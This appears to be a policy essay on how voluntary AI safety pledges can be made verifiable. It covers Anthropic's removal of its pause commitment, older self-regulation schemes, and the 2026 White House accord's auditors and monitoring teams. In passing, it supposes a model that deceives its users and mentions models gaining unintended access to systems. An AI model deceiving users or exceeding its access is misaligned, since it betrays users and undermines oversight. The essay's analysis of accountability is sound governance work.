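The institute isn't neutral either. Axios notes that it has long advocated aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, whose general counsel had publicly disputed OpenAI's reading of its own framework. A strict panel would lower every company's grade without necessarily changing the order, but it could be especially hard on a company like Mistral, whose leaders play down the risks the panel worries about most.

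Tegmark told Axios that the rising response to the survey "shows that they care". That is too generous by the reasoning in the worked example, because a company that doesn't care much could also answer the survey.

### Companies that published a framework and then weakened it

The index also includes a clear case where delivering easy items did not predict keeping a hard one. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all published their frameworks by the Seoul deadline, but the Future of Life Institute found that all four had weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models became too dangerous.

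Anthropic's case is the best documented. The original version of its Responsible Scaling Policy set capability thresholds and listed the safeguards a model needed once it crossed each one. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes that version as one that "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the pause requirement.

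The first of Anthropic's three reasons was that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were also unclear, and stronger models are available before such studies finish.

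Its second reason was political. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act together, but governments had moved slowly and were prioritizing growth and competitiveness.

The third was that one company might not be able to meet the later requirements alone. Anthropic cited the research organization RAND, which had reported that security able to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". The company said it could have kept the old structure by defining the later safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent.

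An executive told Time magazine that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

People disagree about how firm the old promise was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concedes that readers could easily have taken the policy as a binding commitment to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A critic replied that Anthropic employees had explicitly described the policy that way more than a dozen times. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

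Anthropic had been serious about at least part of its policy. In May 2025 it activated the stricter safeguards that the policy required for more dangerous models, including filters that block help with biological weapons. The company says it could do this at a reasonable cost. It dropped the pause when it expected the later safeguards to be far more expensive or impossible. A cheap item can show whether a company is organized and willing to make a small effort, but not what it will do when keeping a promise threatens its market position.

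The new policy also changes what outsiders can check. Anthropic now promises to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, as well as a roadmap of safety goals, and to grade its own progress on those goals. It describes the goals as public targets rather than "hard commitments". Outside experts must review the risk reports in some circumstances, though Anthropic said its models at the time didn't yet require this. The revision replaced a difficult promise with several that are easier to keep. Anthropic could have an excellent record of delivering these documents while committing to much less than before.

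Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. The Future of Life Institute describes Anthropic's new position as a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do.

Other companies have made similar changes. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its safeguards in response to risks from other developers' models if it says so publicly, doesn't increase the overall risk of severe harm and keeps stronger protections than its rivals. Reviewers found that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. They warned that such conditions encourage a race to the bottom, since each company can point to another that does less.

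The four companies aren't necessarily less reliable than Mistral or Zhipu. Only a company that has promised to pause can weaken that promise, and neither Mistral nor Zhipu has published a framework that could contain one. A tracker that counted only withdrawn promises would rank companies that never made any above companies that made promises and withdrew some.

### Evidence from older schemes

Research on AI pledges is recent and covers few organizations. Research on two older subjects has larger samples and uses outcomes that don't depend on what signatories choose to reveal.

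#### Chemical companies

The American chemical industry launched its Responsible Care programme in the late 1980s, after the 1984 disaster at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. Members of the industry's main trade association had to adopt the programme's principles and codes of practice. In the early years, no outside body checked whether members followed the codes, and the association didn't punish those that ignored them.

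*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. It measured pollution by the toxic releases that plants had to report to the federal government, adjusted for how toxic the chemicals were. Members improved more slowly than non-members.

The study tested whether joining the programme predicted better conduct, so it doesn't show whether missing a cheap item predicts worse conduct. It does support the idea that a cheap public act is weak evidence of effort. A company could benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the expensive work to other members, and AI companies can do the same when a pledge has no penalties.

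In the White House scores, members of the Frontier Model Forum did far better than other companies, whereas members of Responsible Care did worse than other chemical firms. This may be because AI companies are different, or because King and Lenox measured pollution while Wang and colleagues measured what companies published. If King and Lenox had scored chemical companies on their published policies, Responsible Care's members might well have come out ahead. AI has no equivalent of the toxic release data, so nobody can yet repeat King and Lenox's test on the forum's members.

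#### Late reports of clinical trials

American law requires the sponsors of many medical trials to post a summary of the results on a public website, normally within a year of collecting the main data. This is a small task compared with running a trial, and anyone can check when it was done. Regulators hadn't fined anyone for missing the deadline when DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) published *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*.

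Of 4,209 clinical trials whose results were due, sponsors had reported 41% on time and 64% on time or late. Companies did better than universities and other non-government sponsors, and organizations that ran many trials did much better than those that ran few.

A drug company has more commercial reasons to hide a bad result than a university does, so bad faith alone doesn't easily explain this pattern. A more likely explanation is that large sponsors employ staff to file the reports, while in a small research group the task falls to whoever has time. The study therefore gives some support to the most innocent explanation for a missed item, that nobody was responsible for it. It didn't examine whether sponsors that reported late also ran worse trials, so it can't show that a late report predicts other failures.

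An earlier study did find that most unpublished trials had negative or doubtful results. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner and colleagues (2008) obtained the US drug regulator's reviews of 74 trials. The regulator considered 38 positive, and researchers had published all but one of those. Of the 36 with negative or doubtful results, 22 had never appeared in a journal.

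This comes closest to the worked example's case of a clear item, since a trial with poor results was about 23 times as likely to go unpublished as a positive one. But it links a missing paper to the results of that trial, not to the sponsor's conduct elsewhere. In AI, the equivalent would be companies publishing test reports more slowly when the tests go badly. That is plausible, but outsiders can't check it because no regulator holds a full set of unpublished results for AI models. SB 53 requires companies to keep the original versions of their reports, so California could one day make a similar comparison for the passages they remove.

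## How to write a pledge that outsiders can verify

A missed item is strong evidence about a signatory only if the pledge made clear what was due, as the worked example with Bayes' rule showed. The pledge's drafters determine how clear it is before anyone signs, and most fixes take only an extra sentence or two.

### The eight parts of a verifiable item

A verifiable item answers eight questions. The last column of the table gives a case in which the answer was missing or unclear.

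| Part | Question to answer | What happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Which organization will do this, and who in it is responsible? | Small research groups often reported trial results late, probably because nobody had the job of filing them |
| Product | What will exist afterwards that people can look at? | IBM published a summary of its existing practices after promising a framework for severe risks |
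| Date | By what day, or how soon after what event? | Google published a model card 22 days after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro and could deny that it was late |
| Place | Where will people find it? | A search for "algorithm" would miss the technology list that New Zealand's police publish |
| Evidence | What must it contain to count? | Cohere and Google described similar limits on access, but only Google got the point |
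| Checker | Who will look, and publish the result? | The Biden administration never set up a way to monitor the 2023 commitments |
| Miss | What will the signatory publish if it is late? | Nothing obliged xAI to explain itself when its updated framework was overdue |
| Change | How may the signatory alter the promise? | Google DeepMind replaced a defined threshold with a vaguer one and gave no clear reason |

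The date needs the most care when an item depends on an event. "With each release" is clear only if the pledge defines a release, for example as the first day anyone outside the company can use the model, whatever the company calls it. A promise to halt development at a risk threshold can't have a calendar date, because the model may never reach the threshold, but the pledge can set a deadline for deciding whether it has. For example, a company could promise to announce, within 30 days of finishing its tests, whether the model reached the threshold and which results it based that decision on. Outsiders could then check for an announcement with every model, including the many that never come near the threshold.

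Companies usually leave out the evidence for security reasons. If a company can't safely publish how it protects its model weights, the pledge can name an outside body that will see the records and state in one line whether the company kept its pledge. The public has to trust that body, so the pledge should disclose who pays it.

Signatories could pledge that if they miss a date, they will publish the reason and a new date within 14 days. There would be no penalty for a miss, so the pledge would stay voluntary, and the explanation would take only a paragraph to write. Outsiders could then tell whether an organization forgot or decided not to bother, instead of having to guess.

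Requiring notice of changes to a pledge is more important than banning them. A signatory is open about a change if it publishes the old text, the new text and its reasons 30 days before the change takes effect. If it can change a promise after the due date, it isn't bound by that date.

Drafters can test their wording before anyone signs by giving the item and a few sample documents to two people who didn't help write it, and asking each separately which documents would count. Wang and colleagues say ambiguous wording was a core source of disagreement between their two scorers. The White House could have found many of the same problems quickly with this test.

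### Three recommendations from the White House scores

Wang and colleagues end up with three recommendations for policymakers, which cover several of the eight parts.

The first recommendation is that commitments should be precise, specifying both the goal and what evidence is enough to show that a company has met it. Most drafters specify only the goal.

Second, commitments should be targeted. The companies that signed in 2023 held different positions in the AI supply chain, which runs from companies that train models to companies that build products on others' models. Wang and colleagues suggest writing commitments for particular companies, or for one layer of the chain with a list of the companies in it. A company could then no longer argue that an item was meant for someone else.

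The third is that the public should be able to verify commitments. For example, Wang and colleagues propose that companies publish a report six months after signing on what they did about each commitment. They particularly want to know whether companies did anything they wouldn't have done anyway. The report alone can't show this, because a company can list old work as new. It would help if each signatory also published a short statement on the day it signed, marking the items it already met. The statement would take almost no effort to write, and no such statements were available for the White House study.

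According to Wang and colleagues, the White House's commitments on image-based sexual abuse (sexual images made or shared without the subject's consent) adopted some of these recommendations. The White House announced the commitments in September 2024, before the study came out, so it must have reached the same conclusions separately.

The clearest improvement was in targeting, because the announcement listed which organizations had accepted which promise. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that collects web pages others use to train models, promised to source its data responsibly. It did not join the five companies that build models in promising to stress-test them. Precision improved less. Four companies promised to remove nude images from their training data, but only "when appropriate" and depending on the model's purpose. Outsiders can't see the training data, so they can't tell whether a company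 removed the images or decided removal wasn't appropriate.

### How the Open Government Partnership reviews promises

The Open Government Partnership has a working system for checking voluntary promises, though the promises are made by governments. Reviewers from outside the government concerned, working for the partnership's Independent Reporting Mechanism, assess each action plan near the start and again after it ends.

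In the first review, reviewers code each commitment as verifiable or not. Roughly, a commitment is verifiable if its aims and actions are specific enough for someone to judge later whether the government carried them out. They also judge whether the commitment would make government more open and how much it could achieve. The second review covers how much the government completed and what early results followed.

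Open Government Partnership's *Transparency and Accountability of Government Algorithm Use*, its entry on New Zealand's algorithm commitment, shows why it helps to assess verifiability and potential for results separately. The reviewers coded the commitment as verifiable but described its potential for results as "modest", a difference that a single score would have hidden. The White House scores combine easy and difficult items in one percentage, so a company can offset a missing security program with a terms-of-use page.

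The label "verifiable" is lenient, since it was applied to New Zealand's vague promise of "tools, guidance and other supports". That promise still has no completion rating, so anyone copying the system for AI companies should set a deadline for the reviewers too.

### Two real items, rewritten

The first item is the 2023 White House commitment to "empowering trust and safety teams", for which Wang and colleagues had to invent their own test. A verifiable version could read:

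> Within 90 days of signing, the chief executive will publish a notice on the company's AI safety page about the team that works to prevent harm from its AI products, whatever that team is called. The notice will name the team's head and give the post the head reports to, the number of full-time staff, and whether the team can delay a launch. By January 31 each year, the company will update these facts and add how many launches the team reviewed the previous year, how many it asked to delay, and how many of those requests executives overruled. The company has delivered the item when all these facts are on a public page that needs no login. A checker named in the pledge will visit the page the day after each deadline and publish the result within 14 days. If the company is late, it will publish the reason and a new date within 14 days. It may change this promise by publishing the old text,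 the new text and its reasons at least 30 days before the next deadline.

The team's name wouldn't matter under this wording, so OpenAI's safety committee or Microsoft's responsible AI council could count. Both companies could deliver the first notice in about a day, and only the annual figures would require them to keep records.

The rewritten item is a smaller promise, because it commits a company to disclosing how much power its team has rather than to empowering the team. A company whose team has three staff and no power to delay anything could publish those facts and deliver the item in full. But readers could judge the disclosure for themselves, and few companies would want to publish a bad one. The number of overruled requests is the most revealing figure, and the one companies would most resist publishing.

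The second item is the transparency promise in New Zealand's Algorithm Charter, with its list of things that transparency "may include". It could read:

> By June 30 each year, the agency's chief executive will publish on data.govt.nz, under the tag "algorithm charter", a list of every algorithm the agency uses in decisions about people and rates as moderate or high risk. Each entry will explain in plain English what the algorithm is for, what information it uses and produces, who uses the result, and whether a person makes the final decision. It will also give the risk rating, the date of the rating and an email address for questions. The agency will publish the number of algorithms it rated as low risk. If the law or security prevents a full entry, the agency will list the algorithm's general purpose and the legal ground for withholding the rest. An agency with nothing to list will publish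 a statement that it has looked and found none. The agency has delivered the item when the list or statement is online and every entry is complete. By July 31, Stats NZ will publish a table showing which agencies delivered, were late or published nothing, with each late agency's reason and new date. Stats NZ may change these requirements after 60 days' public notice, but not for a deadline that has passed.

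Most of the questions come from the page where the Ministry of Justice describes three of its algorithms, so at least one agency has shown it can answer them. If an agency finds nothing, saying so matters as much as the list, because otherwise outsiders can't tell whether it looked.

The agency still rates its own algorithms, and it could keep a risky one off its list by rating it low. Publishing the number of low ratings makes this a little easier to spot, but only someone with access to the agency's systems could confirm it. New Zealand's Auditor-General could examine a few low ratings each year. Stats NZ can check whether a list is online, but it runs the charter, so it has some interest in the charter looking successful.

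### The White House accord, item by item

The six signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence made four undated commitments in September 2026, then accepted five dated items on December 3. Stan lists all five, and none specifies where to publish, what evidence would suffice or who would check. The table gives suggestions for what each item would need so that outsiders could verify it.

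| Item | Due | What an outsider could see | What should count as delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | December 31, 2026 | Nothing, unless the company announces it | A public notice with the team's head, reporting line, size and start date |
| Hire an external auditor | December 31, 2026 | The auditor's name, if either side publishes it | The name, the scope of the work, any other business between the two, and a date for the first report |
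| Announce a roadmap for technical controls | December 31, 2026 | The roadmap | A document that lists each control, the risk it addresses and the date it will be working |
| Have minimum internal standards for the controls | January 31, 2027 | Nothing, unless the company publishes them | The text of the standards, with reasons for anything left out |
| Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee | January 31, 2027 | Nothing, unless the company reports it | The date of the meeting, the members who attended and their conclusion on compliance |

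Of the five items, only the roadmap has to be made public, because a company can't announce something privately. A company could deliver the other four without leaving any public trace, and outsiders couldn't then distinguish it from a company that had done nothing.

A pledge should name the legal entity that has to deliver it, because even the signatory's identity can be unclear. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists xAI among the September signatories, whereas the December statement lists SpaceX. Elon Musk signed, and both names probably refer to the same AI business.

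#### The team

The companies committed in September to an "empowered" internal team, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. That word has the same problem it had in 2023, but the September version gave the team a distinct job, checking that the controls were working and that staff fixed the problems they found. In the December version in The Jerusalem Post, the team's job is "to monitor model safety". Most of the six already employ people who do that, so a company could relabel its existing testers as the new team and arguably keep the December promise without adding the second layer of checking that the accord called for.

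#### The auditor

Hiring an auditor is cheap, although the audit itself may be expensive. A company can sign a contract for a narrow piece of work on December 31 and truthfully report that it has delivered on the item. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so the audit could go on indefinitely without being late.

The companies aren't required to have minimum standards until a month after they hire the auditors, so an auditor may have little to audit against at first. That is a fair reason to set a later deadline for the audit report, but not to leave the deadline out. The item could read: "By December 31, 2026, each company will publish its auditor's name, the scope of the audit and any other business between them. By June 30, 2027, the auditor will publish a summary of its findings, including any that the company disputes or has not fixed."

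#### The roadmap and the standards

The roadmap concerns controls that monitor models "around critical areas". Those areas have not been fully defined, according to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Semafor. The September text offers a starting point. Mascellino reports that its controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, as well as models that gain access to systems in unintended ways. A roadmap that leaves out any of these should count as incomplete, because otherwise a company could meet the deadline with one vague page.

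The item on standards is harder to verify because the standards are "internal". Each company may also choose its own minimum, so the six companies could deliver very different documents. The companies agreed in September to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and they could use those meetings to write one shared minimum. Publishing it would reveal little to an attacker if the technical details stayed in a separate document.

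#### The board committee

The drafters could close the loophole in "will aim to" by deleting "aim to". If a company has a real difficulty, such as having to appoint independent directors first, it could promise to publish the reason for the delay.

#### How to check in January

Six companies with five items each make 30 entries, which one person could track. The tracker should publish the criteria before December 31, so that companies know what the tracker will look for and can't accuse them of changing the rules afterwards. The tracker should also save copies of the companies' announcements on January 1 and February 1, since web pages change. Copies are especially useful because the White House posted the deadlines on X and Trump posted the accord itself on Truth Social.

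Many entries will probably contain only the company's statement that it has delivered. The tracker should record those as "stated, no evidence", separately from both delivery and cases where the company has said nothing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already publish a good deal about safety, so they could supply the evidence with little extra work.

### What supporters and critics want from the accord

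Several of the accord's most prominent supporters have a direct interest in it. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company signed it, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both called it "a start". Jensen Huang of Nvidia said there was no conflict between innovation and safety. According to Basu, David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Duball reports that Trump defended self-policing partly by arguing that the models are complex and that it is "very hard" for an outsider to get into them. If he is right, the external auditors will struggle too, and the companies should explain what access the auditors will get.

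In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) supports the framework as "in many ways a positive step" but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Londono is from outside the industry and writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally prefers self-regulation to new laws.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The five December items support his point, since each company decides what its team, audit and standards will cover.

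Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, makes the most detailed case about the auditors. Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality, and an auditor might even assess controls it had helped to design. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, explain their methods and accept independent review of their work. Their reports should state what they left out, so that customers don't mistake a narrow finding for a general endorsement.

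Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses. Stricter rules on who may audit would probably bring it business and keep out cheaper rivals. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) is also by a professional auditor, who is open about this interest and argues that a credible market protects both the public and careful auditors who might otherwise be undercut. Readers can accept that the accord leaves these gaps without accepting that accreditation is the best way to fill them. Publishing the audit's scope, methods and conflicts of interest would help no matter who does the audit.

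Even a qualified auditor may be unable to answer the question that matters. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. An audit report should therefore state what the auditor could not test, so that the public doesn't read too much into a clean result.

Other critics want enforcement. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reports that nobody knows what repercussions, if any, a company will face for missing the deadlines. According to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026), Democratic congressman Ro Khanna welcomes independent auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders. In the same article, Sacks answers that security laws would already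 punish negligent companies, and safety advocates reply that those laws apply only after the damage is done. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the risks.

Pascal may be right, but enforcement wouldn't make the wording clearer. If Congress copied the accord into law, a court would have to decide what an auditor is and when an audit is late, with no more guidance than a tracker has now. According to the accord, codifying the measures may eventually make sense, which is another reason to define them while the stakes are lower. Khanna's proposal is the easiest to add to the present text because it provides the checker that the text lacks.

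### The Dumfries House Principles

In early December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others signed the ten Dumfries House Principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit that holds conferences on UK-US relations, drafted the principles. Negotiations had begun two months earlier, after King Charles III invited the participants to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland.

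According to LaCasse, developers agree to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control. Other principles concern prudence, fairness, human dignity and the environment. It is unclear whether the signatories regard them as binding.

Four of these companies also signed the White House accord, so the two texts make a useful comparison. On January 1, anyone can ask Nvidia to name its auditor, and a refusal would be informative, but there is no set date for checking whether Nvidia has been prudent. None of the commitments that LaCasse describes involves a document, a deadline or a checker, and hardly any event would prove that a company had broken one. A model that deceived its users would come closest to proving a breach, but its developer could reply that it had designed the model to be honest and that the design had failed.

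The principles may still do some good. A king can bring together people who would not attend a meeting about audit procedures, and employees can quote a public principle when they argue against a decision. Charles stressed the participants' willingness to listen despite "robust debate", but outsiders can't track that. The signatories could add a trackable item with little effort by agreeing that each company will publish, within six months, one decision it made differently because of each principle. Ten short paragraphs would be enough, and a company that couldn't write them all would learn which principles had not changed its decisions.

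### Objections to checkable items

#### They may crowd out what matters

Safety staff who write documents for people tracking the pledge may have less time for safety work. People drafting a pledge may also choose items because they are easy to check. New Zealand's government delivered its forum and toolkit, but the proposals for an oversight body and a public register made no visible progress. Anthropic's policy now contains more reports and no firm promise to pause.

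Neither case proves that the easy items pushed out the hard ones. Anthropic gave other reasons for dropping the pause, and New Zealand's oversight body would have been difficult to set up with or without a toolkit. But the risk is real enough to affect how a pledge is written. The best protection is to pair each easy item with a hard one on the same subject, and to give the hard one its own public report.

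| Cheap item | Hard item to pair with it | What the signatory publishes about the hard item |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Hold back a model that crosses a threshold | After each round of tests, whether the model crossed it and what the company did |
| Hire an external auditor | Fix the problems the auditor finds | The auditor's list of problems still open after six months |
| Name the head of the safety team | Let the team delay a launch | The number of times executives overruled it |
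| Include AI in a bug bounty | Repair serious flaws promptly | The number of valid reports and the typical time to a repair |
| List the algorithms an agency uses | Have outsiders review the riskiest ones | Each reviewer's conclusion and the agency's response |

A tracker should report the easy and difficult halves of a pledge separately and never average them. "Auditor hired, no findings published" is far more informative than "50% complete". With an average, a signatory could do only the easy half and still appear to be halfway to keeping the pledge.

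Pairing doesn't make the hard item fully checkable. A company could choose easy tests and then report that no model crossed its threshold, and outsiders might never know. But it would have made a specific public statement that a whistleblower, a regulator or a later test could contradict.

#### They may invite box-ticking

Once a company knows the criteria, it can write a document that meets them all and changes nothing. More detailed criteria don't solve this and may make it worse, because staff complete a form instead of thinking about the risk. New Zealand's long, detailed impact assessment form, for example, led to no published assessments.

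Short lists of facts are harder to pad than essays about process. Readers can see whether a company has named its auditor, whereas almost any company can write ten pages about its commitment to independent review. The checker can also examine a few entries closely each year without announcing in advance which ones.

Critics can use even a document written to satisfy a tracker, as The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex showed. The risk that organizations will publish documents just to satisfy trackers is therefore a stronger reason not to treat publication as proof of good conduct than not to ask for the documents.

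#### They may deter signatories

Lawyers know that a precise promise is easier to break, so companies might refuse to sign one, or agree only to items they have already delivered. A pledge that every leading company signs could influence the industry more than a stricter one with two signatories.

There is little evidence on how clearer wording and deadlines affect whether organizations sign. Clearer wording might have reassured the New Zealand agency that refused to sign the Algorithm Charter because it feared the work involved. All six companies in the White House accord accepted deadlines two months after signing, which suggests that deadlines alone don't drive companies away. But those deadlines were undemanding, and the companies agreed only to "aim" for the last one, wording they may have bargained for.

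Smaller organizations have a stronger case that verification costs too much. Desai warns that some firms may be unable to afford expensive assurance and wants expectations to match the risks. Naming a contact costs a small developer about as much as it costs Google, but an outside audit takes a much larger share of the small developer's budget. Drafters could require audits only from companies whose models pose the greatest risks.

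They could also let organizations sign most of a pledge and decline particular items, as long as the organizations publish which ones and why. The 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse partly worked this way, since different companies accepted different promises. A company that thinks a deadline is unrealistic could then decline it openly in advance, and a tracker would not have to guess whether the company's silence meant refusal, delay or neglect.
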